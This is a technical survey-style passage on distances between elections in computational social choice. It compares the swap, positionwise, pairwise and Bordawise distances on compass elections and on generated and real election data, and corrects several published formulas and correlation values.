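The compass elections show whether such disagreements persist as the number of candidates grows. The table gives the distances per voter for an even number of candidates m, where ID stands for identity and ST for stratification. The formulas come from Boehmer and colleagues and from *Map of Elections*, with the corrections explained below.

| Pair | Swap | Positionwise | ℓ1 variant | Pairwise | Bordawise |
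|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID–UN | m(m−1)/4 | (m²−1)/3 | 2(m−1) | m(m−1)/2 | m(m²−1)/12 |
| ID–AN | m(m−1)/4 | m²/4 | m | m(m−1)/2 | m(m²−1)/12 |
| ID–ST | m(m−2)/8 | (m²−4)/6 | 2(m−2) | m(m−2)/4 | m(m²−4)/48 |
| UN–AN | derived below | (m²−4)/6 | 2(m−2) | 0 | 0 |
| UN–ST | m²/8 | m²/4 | m | m²/4 | m³/16 |
| AN–ST | derived below | 13m²/48 − 1/3 | 2(m−2) | m²/4 | m³/16 |

The positionwise formula for AN–ST requires m to be divisible by 4. The discrete distance is left out because it is close to 1 per voter for every pair except ID–AN, where it is 1/2.

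Two entries for the ℓ1 variant differ from the table published by Boehmer and colleagues, which gives nm/2 for ID–AN and m/2 for UN–ST with n voters. Both should be nm. For ID–AN, take four voters and four candidates. Candidate a is first in all four votes of ID, but first in two and last in two of AN, so its columns (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 2) differ by 4. The same holds for the other three candidates, so the total is 16, or nm, instead of 8. For UN–ST, each of the m² entries differs by 1/m per voter, which adds up to m per voter and nm overall. *Map of Elections* has the correct values for both.

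The published Bordawise distances from ST are also wrong. With eight candidates, every voter gives those in the better half 7, 6, 5 and 4 points in some order, an average of 5.5. For this average, *Map of Elections* uses 3(m−1)/4, which is 5.25. The correct distance between ST and UN is 32 per voter, against 28 in *Map of Elections* and 31.5 in the 2022 table. The 2022 table also conflicts with a theorem from the same study, which requires the distances from ID and UN to add up to the distance between ID and UN. That distance is 42, but the printed values for ST add up to 14 + 31.5 = 45.5.

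### The swap distance from AN

Boehmer and colleagues, who give only bounds for the swap distance between UN and AN, doubt whether a closed formula exists. An exact value is nevertheless easy to compute. Let T = m(m−1)/2 be the number of candidate pairs. If a vote in UN orders k pairs differently from the first camp of AN, it orders the other T − k pairs differently from the second camp. It would be cheapest to match every vote with the nearer camp, at a cost of min(k, T − k). Each camp must receive exactly half of the votes, but this is no obstacle. UN contains the reverse of every ranking equally often, and if a ranking is nearer to one camp, its reverse is nearer to the other. Hence

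swap(UN, AN) = n × the average of min(k, T − k) over all m! rankings.

With three candidates, one ranking has k = 0, two have k = 1, two have k = 2 and one has k = 3. The average is 4/6, which gives the 4 swaps between X and Z. For larger m, the number of rankings with each k can be computed by adding one candidate at a time, since inserting the m-th candidate adds between 0 and m − 1 reversed pairs, depending on its position. The average is 10.75 swaps for eight candidates and 17.99 for ten.

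The distance between AN and ST follows in the same way. All votes in ST agree on the m²/4 pairs with one candidate from each half. Whatever such a pair costs for votes matched with one camp, it saves for votes matched with the other, so together these pairs always cost m²/8 per voter. The remaining J = m(m−2)/4 pairs lie within the halves. If a vote orders j of them differently from the first camp, then

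swap(AN, ST) = n × (m²/8 + the average of min(j, J − j) over all votes in ST).

For eight candidates, this is 8 + 4.35 = 12.35 swaps per voter.

### Eight candidates compared

Dividing by the ID–UN distance puts all the distances on the same scale. With eight candidates, the shares are:

| Pair | Discrete | Swap | Positionwise | ℓ1 variant | Pairwise | Bordawise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID–UN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
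| ID–AN | 0.50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| ID–ST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| UN–AN | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| UN–ST | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| AN–ST | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

ST is closer to UN than AN is under the swap distance (0.57 versus 0.77), but AN is closer under the positionwise distance (0.48 versus 0.76).

In AN, as in UN, half of the voters rank each candidate in the upper half and half rank it in the lower half. Turning AN into UN therefore only requires spreading each candidate's positions out within each half. In ST, every candidate is confined to one half, so half of the voters have to move it to the other half, by m/2 places each. The swap distance gives more weight to AN having only two different rankings, which are opposites. With many candidates, a random vote is not much closer to one of them than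 to the other. ST is closer to UN under this distance, because each vote in UN can be matched with a vote in ST that has the same order within each half of the candidates, so only pairs with one candidate from each half have to change.

This disagreement depends on the number of candidates. With four, AN is also closer to UN than ST is under the swap distance, at 1.83 swaps per voter against 2. With six, ST is closer, at 0.60 of the ID–UN distance against 0.71 for AN. As the number of candidates grows, AN's share of the ID–UN distance rises towards 1, reaching 0.80 with ten candidates and about 0.95 with a hundred, while ST's falls towards 1/2. An exhaustive comparison of elections with three or four candidates would therefore not show this reversal.

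The ℓ1 variant puts ST closer than AN to UN, as the swap distance does, but it also puts AN closer to ID than to UN, and ST closer to UN than to ID, both contrary to the swap distance. The pairwise shares equal the swap shares except for UN–AN and AN–ST, where the opposite votes in AN cancel out.

The six pairs allow 15 comparisons of which of two pairs is farther apart. The swap distance ties ID–UN with ID–AN and orders the other 14. With eight candidates, the other distances compare with it as follows:

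| Distance | Same order | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Bordawise | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Positionwise | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Discrete | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| ℓ1 variant | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The pairwise and Bordawise distances score slightly better than the positionwise distance, even though neither distinguishes UN from AN. The count gives this failure the same weight as any other misordering, and four extreme elections are a small sample. Still, the result shows that a distance can fail completely on one pair of elections and order most other pairs correctly.

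Boehmer and colleagues judge the distances by how far apart they place the compass elections, since the smallest nonzero distance is always 1, 2 or 4. But a wide separation is weak evidence of quality. With eight candidates, the Bordawise distance places ID and UN 42 units per voter apart and the swap distance only 14, yet under the Bordawise distance every election lies on a shortest path between ID and UN.

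### Why no two elections are farther apart than ID and UN

*Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* conjectured that ID and UN are the farthest pair under the positionwise distance, after an integer program confirmed it for three to seven candidates. A year later, Boehmer and colleagues proved it for all six distances in the table above.

For five of the six, the bound follows from the averaging argument already used for the swap distance, which is that the best candidate matching is at least as good as the average one. UN looks the same under every matching, so when it is one of the two elections, all matchings give the same distance.

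For the discrete distance, a renamed vote equals a given vote under exactly one of the m! matchings, so the average distance over the matchings is n(1 − 1/m!), which is the ID–UN distance. The pairwise distance is at most twice the swap distance, whose maximum is n·m(m−1)/4, so it is at most n·m(m−1)/2, which is again the ID–UN distance. The published proof for the pairwise distance uses a different argument, which wrongly assumes that exchanging M(c, d) with M(d, c) throughout the majority table gives the same election with its candidates reordered. This exchange reverses every vote, which can produce an election that is not isomorphic to the original. The theorem still holds because the bound follows from the swap distance.

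The ℓ1 variant of the positionwise distance needs a different average. Take two frequency matrices and let x and y be entries that meet under some matching of the columns. Since both are between 0 and 1, min(x, y) is at least xy, and so

|x − y| = x + y − 2 min(x, y) ≤ x + y − 2xy.

The entries of each matrix add up to m, so the ℓ1 distance under this matching is at most 2m minus twice the sum of all products xy. The columns of the second matrix can be shifted cyclically in m ways. Over all m shifts, each x is multiplied once by every entry in the same row of the second matrix, and that row adds up to 1. The products therefore add up to m over all shifts, or 1 per shift on average. At least one shift has a sum of at least 1, so the distance is at most 2m − 2, the ID–UN value.

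The bound of (m² − 1)/3 for the earth mover's version follows from the Spearman distance. Applying the same argument to running sums, where row j adds up to j instead of 1, also gives the bound directly.

The Bordawise distance involves no matching of candidates, so the proof uses the shortest paths instead. Let D be the distance between ID and UN. Any election's distances from ID and UN add up to D, so the four distances for two elections add up to 2D. Therefore, either the two distances from ID or the two from UN add up to at most D, and by the triangle inequality the elections are at most D apart.

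Under the swap, pairwise and Bordawise distances, ID and UN are not the only farthest pair. AN is as far from ID as UN is, and so is any other election in which every head-to-head comparison is a tie.

### Finer and coarser distances

A distance d is at least as fine as a distance d' if any two elections at distance 0 under d are also at distance 0 under d'. It is finer if, in addition, the converse fails. The isomorphic discrete, swap and Spearman distances are equally fine, since each is 0 only for isomorphic elections. Boehmer and colleagues proved that the discrete and swap distances are finer than the positionwise and pairwise distances, which are both finer than the Bordawise distance.

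The positionwise distance is zero between elections X and Y but positive between X and Z. The pairwise distance is positive between X and Y but zero between X and Z, so neither distance is finer than the other. Both are coarser than the swap distance, which is positive for both pairs. The Bordawise distance is zero for both pairs.

The 4,095 different elections with four candidates and five voters fall into groups whose members are at distance zero from one another. These groups contain on average 2.3 elections under the positionwise distance, 8 under the pairwise distance and 31 under the Bordawise distance. The positionwise distance has more than three times as many groups as the pairwise distance, but it is not finer, because some elections at positionwise distance zero have a nonzero pairwise distance.

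Fineness also doesn't make a distance good, because it concerns only which elections are at distance 0. The discrete distance is as fine as possible, yet it can get even large differences wrong. Suppose that in an election V, 54 voters rank ten candidates almost identically. Each voter's ranking differs from a common ranking by one swap of adjacent candidates, and each of the nine possible swaps occurs six times. The table gives the distances of V and AN from ID, as shares of the distance between ID and UN.

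| Distance from ID | V | AN |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 89% | 50% |
| Swap | 4% | 100% |
| Positionwise | 6% | 76% |
| ℓ1 variant | 22% | 56% |
| Pairwise | 4% | 100% |
| Bordawise | 1% | 100% |

The discrete distance places AN, an electorate split into two opposite camps, closer to perfect agreement than V, in which every voter is a single swap from the same ranking. This is because AN contains 27 copies of each of its two rankings, while at most six votes in V are identical. All the other distances correctly place V closer, including the Bordawise distance, which is the coarsest.

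A coarse distance is also easy to make finer. Adding a thousandth of the isomorphic discrete distance to the Bordawise distance gives a sum that still obeys the triangle inequality, takes polynomial time to compute and separates all 4,095 elections with four candidates and five voters. But Bordawise distances between elections are whole numbers and the added term is at most 0.004, so it can only break ties and cannot correct the order of any two elections that the Bordawise distance ordered wrongly.

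Separating the reference elections does not guarantee that a distance is good either. Faliszewski and colleagues construct a distance from three yes-or-no questions: whether an election is isomorphic to some ID election, some AN election or some UN election. It puts these three types at equal distances from one another and all elections of the same type at distance 0, whatever their size, which no extension of the swap or positionwise distance can do. But it also puts any two elections that belong to none of the three types at distance 0.

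## How closely the cheaper distances follow the swap distance on large samples

Four compass elections are too few to show how well a fast distance can replace the isomorphic swap distance, so Boehmer and colleagues compared the distances on two larger samples. One contains every distinct election with three or four candidates and three to five voters. The other contains 340 elections with 10 candidates and 50 voters, randomly generated from 13 statistical cultures, which are probability models for votes.

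### The statistical cultures

- In impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely for every voter.
- In the Mallows model, votes scatter around a central ranking, and each swap away from it multiplies a vote's probability by a constant φ. All votes are identical at φ = 0, and the model becomes impartial culture at φ = 1.
- The urn model starts with one copy of each ranking. Each ranking drawn goes back together with extra copies of itself, numbering α times the urn's original contents, so the second vote repeats the first with a probability of about α/(1 + α).
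- In Euclidean models, where voters prefer nearby candidates, the positions of both are random points on an interval, in a disc, in a cube or on a circle.
- Two models generate single-peaked votes along a line of candidates. In Walsh's version all such rankings are equally likely. In Conitzer's version the voter's favourite is random, and each next choice is the nearest unranked candidate on the left or the right with equal probability.
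- A further model applies the same idea to candidates arranged on a circle.
- The single-crossing model starts from one ranking and swaps random neighbours, never undoing a swap, until the ranking is reversed. Each voter receives one of the 46 rankings that appear along the way.
- Group-separable models let each voter randomly reverse the branchings of a tree of candidates. A balanced tree keeps dividing the candidates into halves, while a caterpillar tree splits off one candidate at a time.

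The two single-peaked versions differ more than you would expect from their definitions. With ten candidates, the ranking that runs from the left end of the line to the right has a probability of 1/10 in Conitzer's version and 1/512 in Walsh's. The reverse ranking is just as likely in each version, so in a Conitzer election with 50 voters, about ten hold one of these two rankings.

The sample has 60 elections each from the Mallows and urn models and 20 from each of the other eleven. The values of φ and α vary from election to election, so the elections from these two models range from near consensus to near disorder. Most of the other models produce elections that are similar to one another.

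### Correlations over the whole sample

Boehmer and colleagues used Pearson's correlation coefficient to measure how closely each distance agrees with the swap distance. The coefficient is 1 if one distance is an increasing linear function of the other and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The next table gives the results and revised Bordawise values from *Map of Elections*, Szufa's doctoral thesis, which uses the same data.

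| Candidates × voters | Positionwise | Pairwise | ℓ1 variant | Discrete | Bordawise (2022) | Bordawise (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.942 | 0.860 | 0.748 | 0.614 | 0.587 | 0.817 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.697 | 0.636 | 0.659 | 0.737 |
| 3 × 5 | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.759 | 0.680 | 0.606 | 0.747 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.577 | 0.402 | 0.442 | 0.675 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.782 | 0.689 | 0.561 | 0.434 | 0.415 | 0.610 |
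| 4 × 5 | 0.772 | 0.672 | 0.567 | 0.432 | 0.439 | 0.606 |
| 10 × 50 (340 elections) | 0.745 | 0.708 | 0.563 | 0.342 | 0.430 | 0.713 |

The smallest case, with three candidates and three voters, has ten different elections and therefore 45 pairs, few enough to check by hand. In 42 of these pairs, the positionwise distance is exactly twice the swap distance, and the correlation over all 45 is 0.942, as published. For the swap and Bordawise distances, the products of their deviations from their means add up to 36.44, and the squared deviations add up to 24.31 for swap and 81.78 for Bordawise. The correlation is therefore 36.44/√(24.31 × 81.78) = 0.817, which is the revised value. The 2022 value for this case is wrong, and the rest of that column is probably wrong too.

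With the 2022 values, the positionwise distance is far ahead of every other distance except the pairwise one, but with the revised values, the Bordawise distance comes second on the 340 elections, only 0.03 behind. The Bordawise distance compares only sorted lists of Borda scores, and it places every election on a shortest path between identity (ID) and uniformity (UN). A distance can therefore score well on this sample mainly by measuring how far the voters are from consensus.

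*Map of Elections* attributes the high pairwise and Bordawise values to the many Mallows and urn elections. These make up 120 of the 340 elections, and 58% of all pairs include at least one. In the samples of small elections, where each different election counts once, the positionwise distance leads the Bordawise distance more clearly, for example by 0.772 to 0.606 for four candidates and five voters. How closely a distance appears to follow the swap distance therefore depends partly on which models generate the elections.

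### Correlations within a single culture

The next table gives the correlation with the swap distance for pairs of elections from the same culture. The Bordawise column again uses the revised values.

| Culture | Positionwise | Pairwise | ℓ1 variant | Discrete | Bordawise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 0.481 | 0.525 | 0.114 | −0.039 | 0.471 |
| Single-peaked (Conitzer) | 0.471 | −0.142 | 0.727 | 0.976 | −0.015 |
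| Single-peaked (Walsh) | 0.377 | −0.119 | 0.467 | 0.700 | 0.111 |
| Single-peaked on a circle | 0.297 | −0.074 | 0.409 | 0.622 | 0.079 |
| Single-crossing | 0.252 | 0.123 | 0.248 | 0.625 | 0.098 |
| Euclidean, interval | 0.242 | 0.101 | 0.219 | 0.606 | 0.088 |
| Euclidean, disc | 0.337 | 0.203 | 0.317 | 0.636 | 0.149 |
| Euclidean, cube | 0.406 | 0.311 | 0.347 | 0.670 | 0.286 |
| Euclidean, circle | 0.406 | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.651 | 0.287 |
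| Urn | 0.840 | 0.803 | 0.860 | 0.102 | 0.772 |
| Mallows | 0.860 | 0.839 | 0.784 | 0.255 | 0.820 |
| Group-separable, balanced | 0.863 | 0.844 | 0.793 | 0.259 | 0.822 |
| Group-separable, caterpillar | 0.864 | 0.845 | 0.795 | 0.252 | 0.824 |

In the first nine rows, the positionwise distance never reaches 0.5. This is partly because elections from one culture tend to be about equally far apart, so chance differences between samples outweigh the little real variation there is. This problem does not arise for the Mallows and urn models because their parameters vary.

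Although coarse, the discrete distance has the highest correlation with the swap distance in eight of the 13 cultures, probably because these cultures restrict which votes can appear. With ten candidates, there are only 512 single-peaked rankings for a given line, and a single-crossing election draws on 46. Two such elections can share many votes under a suitable renaming of the candidates, and the number of unmatched votes indicates how similar the elections are. Impartial culture draws on all 3.6 million rankings, so almost every pair of elections is at the same discrete distance and the correlation disappears. The correlation is also low for the sample as a whole, at 0.342.

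The discrete distance's value of 0.976 for Conitzer's model is hard to explain. Szufa and colleagues observe that these elections resemble Euclidean elections on an interval, for which the value is only 0.606.

The last three rows are even more suspicious, since they differ from one another by at most 0.011 in any column. The models give no reason to expect such close agreement. All 20 balanced elections come from the same kind of tree with no parameter to vary, so their correlations should look like those of other fixed cultures. Group-separable elections with ten candidates also draw on 512 rankings, as many as single-peaked ones, yet their discrete correlation is about 0.25 instead of 0.6 or more. Mallows elections may have been included by mistake in the group-separable calculations. *Map of Elections* repeats these rows with only the Bordawise values changed. Without these three rows,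 the positionwise distance leads only for the Mallows model.

### What a correlation of 0.745 means for two particular pairs

Szufa and colleagues call 0.745 a strong correlation. Its square is 0.56, so a linear formula that predicts swap distance from positionwise distance accounts for 56% of the variance in swap distances. The formula's typical error is about two thirds (√(1 − 0.56)) of the error from always guessing the average swap distance.

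Suppose that we want to know which of two pairs of elections is closer by the swap distance. If the two distances followed a joint normal distribution, the positionwise distance would order two randomly chosen pairs correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.745)/π ≈ 0.77.

For two pairs drawn from impartial culture, where the correlation is 0.481, the same formula gives 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are rough, because real distances have a maximum and fall into clusters. Errors are also more likely when the two swap distances are close together, which is often when a researcher most needs help ordering them.

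The positionwise distance is at most twice the swap distance, so it sets a lower limit on the swap distance for every pair of elections, whereas the correlation guarantees nothing about a particular comparison. With ten candidates, a pair at 60% of the largest positionwise distance must be at 44% or more of the largest swap distance. The positionwise distance sets no comparable upper limit, so a smaller positionwise distance never proves by itself that a pair is closer by the swap distance.

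Errors also may not average out over many elections, because a distance can be wrong in the same way for every election from a given culture.

### Where the maps differ

Boehmer and colleagues find the swap map and both positionwise maps "remarkably similar", but the maps differ on group-separable elections. Under the swap distance, caterpillar elections are closer to impartial culture than balanced elections are, and under the positionwise distances the order is reversed. They report the same reversal in the distances themselves, so it does not come from drawing the elections in a plane. *Map of Elections* also reports a reversal for antagonism (AN), with balanced elections closer to it under the swap distance and caterpillar elections closer under the positionwise distances.

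Four candidates are enough to reproduce both reversals. A balanced tree that separates a and b from c and d allows eight rankings. So does a caterpillar tree that splits off a first and then b. If each of the eight rankings occurs three times, both elections have 24 voters, and their distances from UN and AN are:

| Election | Swap, from UN | Positionwise, from UN | Swap, from AN | Positionwise, from AN |
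|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 24 | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Caterpillar | 20 | 24 | 36 | 24 |

In the balanced election, every candidate takes every place equally often, so it has the same position matrix as UN. In the caterpillar election, a is always first or last, like two of the four candidates in AN. Under the positionwise distance, the balanced election is therefore at UN and the caterpillar election is halfway between UN and AN.

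The swap distance compares whole votes. Of the 24 rankings in UN, eight, such as a c d b, are two swaps away from the nearest ranking that the balanced tree allows. Only four are that far from the nearest ranking that the caterpillar tree allows, so the caterpillar election is closer to UN. The balanced election's position matrix also equals that of UN for eight candidates. With ten, the tree cannot divide the candidates evenly at every step, so the match is only approximate.

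Other differences also concern the area between UN and AN. *Map of Elections* finds that the swap distance separates impartial culture from preferences that are single-peaked on a circle far better than the positionwise distances do. Boehmer and colleagues note that the positionwise distance fails to separate balanced group-separable elections from Euclidean elections on a circle, while its ℓ1 variant separates them clearly. The two variants are 0 for exactly the same pairs of elections, so this difference must come from how they weigh small departures from equal frequencies. The ℓ1 variant is therefore more useful here, despite its lower overall correlation.

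Stratification (ST), in which voters agree only on which half of the candidates is better, is one of the extreme points on the positionwise maps. It is less prominent on the swap map, where the space extends between ID, UN and AN.

According to Boehmer and colleagues, few real elections fall between UN and AN. Many generated elections do, so the weakness matters most in studies that use them. The researchers call for a distance that works better in this area.

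The more recent DAP distance compares elections by their diversity, agreement and polarization, and Faliszewski and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with the swap distance. They also drew maps of elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters, leaving half of the elections complete and truncating the rest. The DAP map resembled the swap map of a similar set of complete elections, with some loss of quality, while the positionwise map resembled the earlier positionwise map. But diversity and polarization are computed from swap distances between votes, so some of the DAP distance's similarity to the swap distance is built in. That similarity is weaker evidence of quality than it would be for a distance defined independently of swaps.

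### The swap distance as a yardstick

All these comparisons assume that the swap distance is the right standard. Faliszewski and colleagues write that researchers consider isomorphic distances, such as the swap distance, superior whenever they can compute them. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* accordingly uses the swap distance for its maps, which is feasible because its elections have few candidates.

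Szufa and colleagues prefer the isomorphic swap and Spearman distances because these distances are 0 only for isomorphic elections, change only slightly when a vote changes slightly, and treat all places in a vote alike. These properties don't single out the swap distance. The isomorphic discrete distance also has all three, since changing one vote changes it by at most 1, yet nobody proposes it as a standard. Treating all places alike is also a choice that doesn't suit every application.

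The choice between the swap and Spearman distances seems to matter little in this sample of 340 elections. *Map of Elections* reports a correlation of 0.99 between the two distances and very similar maps, even though AN is as far from ID as UN is under only one of them.

However, even a correlation of 0.99 leaves room for a different ranking of the cheaper distances. If two distances correlate at 0.99, a third that correlates at r with one of them must have a correlation with the other within √(1 − r²) × √(1 − 0.99²) of 0.99r. With the Spearman distance as the standard, the possible ranges are:

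| Distance | Correlation with swap | Possible correlation with Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Positionwise | 0.745 | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| Bordawise | 0.713 | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Pairwise | 0.708 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so the swap results do not show which of the three would follow the Spearman distance most closely. The positionwise distance would probably follow the Spearman distance more closely than the swap distance, because, like Spearman, it measures how many places candidates move. The pairwise distance counts reversed comparisons, as the swap distance does, so it would probably follow Spearman less closely.

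The experiment therefore supports only the claim that, on this mixture of elections, the positionwise distance follows the swap distance slightly better than the other faster-to-compute distances do. It cannot show that the swap distance captures the kind of similarity a given study needs. Faliszewski and colleagues, who proposed DAP, similarly write that, for maps in general, no single method suits every application.

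## What studies built on distances conclude, and whether the distance matters

Researchers have to check separately for each conclusion whether the choice of distance matters. A fast distance can support a particular conclusion even if it puts many pairs of elections in the wrong order. It can also fail on the elections that a study is about, even if it correlates well with the swap distance.

### A map of real elections

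Szufa and colleagues used the positionwise distance to map 165 elections based on real data. Their eleven sources include council elections in Glasgow and Aspen, Irish constituencies, votes held by trade unions and other organisations, competitions in cycling, speed skating and figure skating, and surveys about T-shirt designs, sushi and cities. They prepared the data in three steps:

1. They broke ties at random and completed partial votes one candidate at a time. Each time, they copied the next candidate from a randomly chosen vote that began in the same way, or picked one at random if there was no such vote.
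2. They kept the ten candidates with the best average positions.
3. They drew 15 elections of 100 votes from each source.

The resulting elections occupy only a small part of the map. Most political elections lie close together, near elections generated by the Mallows model, in which votes scatter around a central ranking. Sports elections are more spread out and mostly closer to identity (ID). Real elections rarely fall near antagonism (AN), where two equal camps hold opposite rankings.

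Szufa and colleagues also looked for the Mallows parameter that best matches each type of data. They use a rescaled parameter, norm-φ, which is the expected swap distance between a vote and the central ranking, divided by its value when all rankings are equally likely. Votes are all identical at 0 and random at 1. The distances in the table are fractions of the distance between ID and uniformity (UN).

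| Type of election | Best norm-φ | Average distance from Mallows elections |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.750 | 0.15 |
| Survey | 0.730 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.534 | 0.27 |

They recommend values between 0.7 and 0.8 for generating realistic elections, and between 0.5 and 0.8 for covering the whole range of real ones.

### Fitting models with expected frequency matrices

*Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) presents a more systematic way to match models to data. The method measures the distance between a real election and a model's expected frequency matrix, which gives the probability of each candidate taking each place, and chooses the model parameter that minimizes this distance.

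Take Walsh's model with four candidates on a line from a to d. It makes the eight single-peaked votes equally likely, which gives this matrix:

| Place | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Only the two ends of the line can come last. With m candidates, the probability that the j-th candidate on the line takes place i is

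[C(m−i, j−1) + C(m−i, j−i)] / 2^(m−i+1),

where C(p, q) is the number of ways to choose q objects from p, and 0 if q is negative or larger than p. For the Mallows model, the method counts the votes that are k swaps from the central ranking and have a given candidate at a given place. It builds up these counts by adding one candidate at a time, and then weights each count by φ to the power k.

Boehmer and colleagues fitted three families of models to the same 165 elections: the Mallows model, and the Walsh and Conitzer models of single-peaked votes with Mallows noise added to each vote. The Mallows model was closest for all but 20 elections. Choosing the best family for each election, instead of always using the Mallows model, reduced the average distance by only 0.0007. The table shows the distance between each of five elections and the best-fitting member of each family.

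| Election | Mallows | Noisy Walsh | Noisy Conitzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure skating, first example | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Figure skating, second example | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Aspen | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Irish | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Cities survey | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

On average, the elections were 0.14 from the closest model. Some of this distance is due to chance, since an election with 100 completely random votes is on average 0.09 from the matrix of its own model. The first figure skating election is so far from every model that chance is unlikely to explain it.

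The votes in the cities survey are equally close to a nearly random Mallows model and to two models with some left-to-right structure, so the fit does not identify a model. Some of the randomness also comes from how the data were prepared. Respondents ranked only their six favourite cities, and Szufa and colleagues report that their method filled in the rest at random.

The best-fitting model can also depend on the number of candidates. The Walsh matrix is 0.44 from ID with 10 candidates but 0.09 with 300, because the typical spread of a candidate's positions grows more slowly than the number of candidates.

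Boehmer and colleagues made one comparison that involves the swap distance, between their fitted Mallows parameters and the maximum-likelihood estimates, which are the parameters that make the observed votes most probable. At the maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected swap distance from the central ranking equals the votes' average swap distance from their Kemeny ranking, so on the norm-φ scale the estimate is the election's isomorphic swap distance from ID, as a share of the maximum. The two sets of parameters had a correlation of 0.976 and differed by 0.017 on average, though by as much as 0.197 in one case.

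So for these elections, the positionwise distance measures closeness to consensus in nearly the same way as the swap distance. The comparison does not test whether the Mallows model would still fit better than the other models under the swap distance. Neither study repeated its map or its choice among models under that distance. Doing so with eight candidates would be feasible, because *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* uses swap distances for the 42,486 pairs among 292 elections of that size, and 165 elections have only 13,530 pairs.

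### Does the distance create the gap near AN?

The positionwise distance separates elections poorly in the area between UN and AN, but this does not explain the lack of real elections near AN. Any election close to AN in swap distance is also close to it in positionwise distance, because the positionwise distance is never more than twice the swap distance. With ten candidates, any election whose swap distance from AN is at most 10% of the maximum has a positionwise distance from AN of at most 14% of the maximum, so if there are no elections within the second range, there are none within the first.

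The positionwise distance can, however, hide less extreme forms of polarization. Suppose two parties have five candidates each. Half of the voters rank every candidate of the first party above every candidate of the second, and the other half do the opposite. Within each party, all orders are equally common. Each candidate then appears at every place equally often, so the election is at positionwise distance 0 from UN.

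The swap distance shows the division. To compare this election with AN, we can match each vote with the camp that prefers the same party. The 25 pairs of candidates from different parties then need no swaps. The 20 pairs within the parties are in the opposite order half of the time, which requires 10 swaps per voter on average. No other matching needs fewer swaps.

| Distance from AN, as a share of the maximum | Two-party election | UN |
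|---|---|---|
| Positionwise | 48% | 48% |
| Swap | 44% | 80% |

A positionwise map would therefore show this partisan electorate in the same place as one with completely random votes. The map supports the claim that few of these elections resemble AN, but not that few are polarized.

Boehmer and colleagues also fitted mixtures of two Mallows models with opposite central rankings. This reduced the average distance by only about 0.02, and for most elections the best-fitting share of reversed votes was close to zero. That is further evidence against two mirror-image camps. But the method would still not detect the two-party electorate, because that electorate's matrix fits a fully random Mallows model perfectly.

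Keeping only ten candidates from each election could also hide polarization, because a candidate whom half the voters rank first and half rank last has a middling average position and may be dropped. This matters little for the political elections, which had 11 to 13 candidates on average, but more for the Tour de France elections, which had about 55, and the Giro d'Italia elections, which had about 152.

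The best support for the broader claim comes from a map based on another distance, the DAP map of PrefLib by Faliszewski and colleagues, which also has an empty area near AN. This map uses a polarization index computed from the votes themselves. For complete votes, the index is 0.56 for the two-party electorate and 0.20 for UN with ten candidates, so the two would not coincide on the map. The map also uses different elections and different rules for incomplete votes, so it does not isolate the effect of the distance. Those rules can lower the index for truncated votes, so the map may still understate polarization where many voters rank only a few candidates.

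### Agreement, diversity and polarization

The indices behind the DAP distance come from the 2023 study of 292 elections, each with 8 candidates and 96 voters. For complete votes, agreement A is the average head-to-head margin, as in DAP, and polarization is again P = 2 × (K₁ − K₂) / T, with T = n·m(m−1)/2. But the i representative rankings behind Kᵢ can be any rankings, not only votes from the election, and diversity has a different formula:

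D = (K₁ + K₂/2 + K₃/3 + … + Kₙ/n) / T.

The original diversity uses up to n representative rankings with decreasing weights, while DAP uses five, so their values differ. Election G, with the votes a b c, b a c and c b a, has K₁ = 3, K₂ = 1 and K₃ = 0, so its original diversity is (3 + 1/2)/9 = 0.389, compared with 0.178 in DAP. AN has an original diversity of 0.5, compared with 0.2 in DAP.

Because Kᵢ is hard to compute exactly, the study uses only votes cast as representatives, which at most doubles the smallest possible total distance. This bound holds because each ideal representative can be replaced with the vote closest to it. That vote is no farther from the representative than any voter assigned to it, so by the triangle inequality no voter's distance more than doubles. As with DAP, a local search approximates the best choice of votes.

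On the swap map, the agreement index falls with distance from ID, the diversity index with distance from an approximate UN, and the polarization index with distance from AN, each with a correlation stronger than −0.9. Plotting the elections by agreement and diversity alone, and stretching the result into a triangle, gave a picture very similar to the map.

Part of this match follows from the definitions. K₁ is the isomorphic swap distance from ID, and if the majority comparisons contain no cycle,

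A = 1 − 2K₁/T.

If three voters rank a b c and two rank b c a, the margins are 1/5, 1/5 and 1, so the agreement A is 7/15. The distance from ID is 4 and T is 15, which gives the same value, 1 − (2 × 4)/15 = 7/15. For elections of equal size without cycles, agreement and distance from ID therefore have a correlation of exactly −1.

Polarization also has a built-in link to distance from AN. Let s be an election's swap distance from AN. The two rankings in the best-matching copy of AN can serve as representatives, so K₂ is at most s. ID and AN are T/2 apart, so K₁ is at least T/2 − s by the triangle inequality. Hence

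P ≥ 1 − 4s/T.

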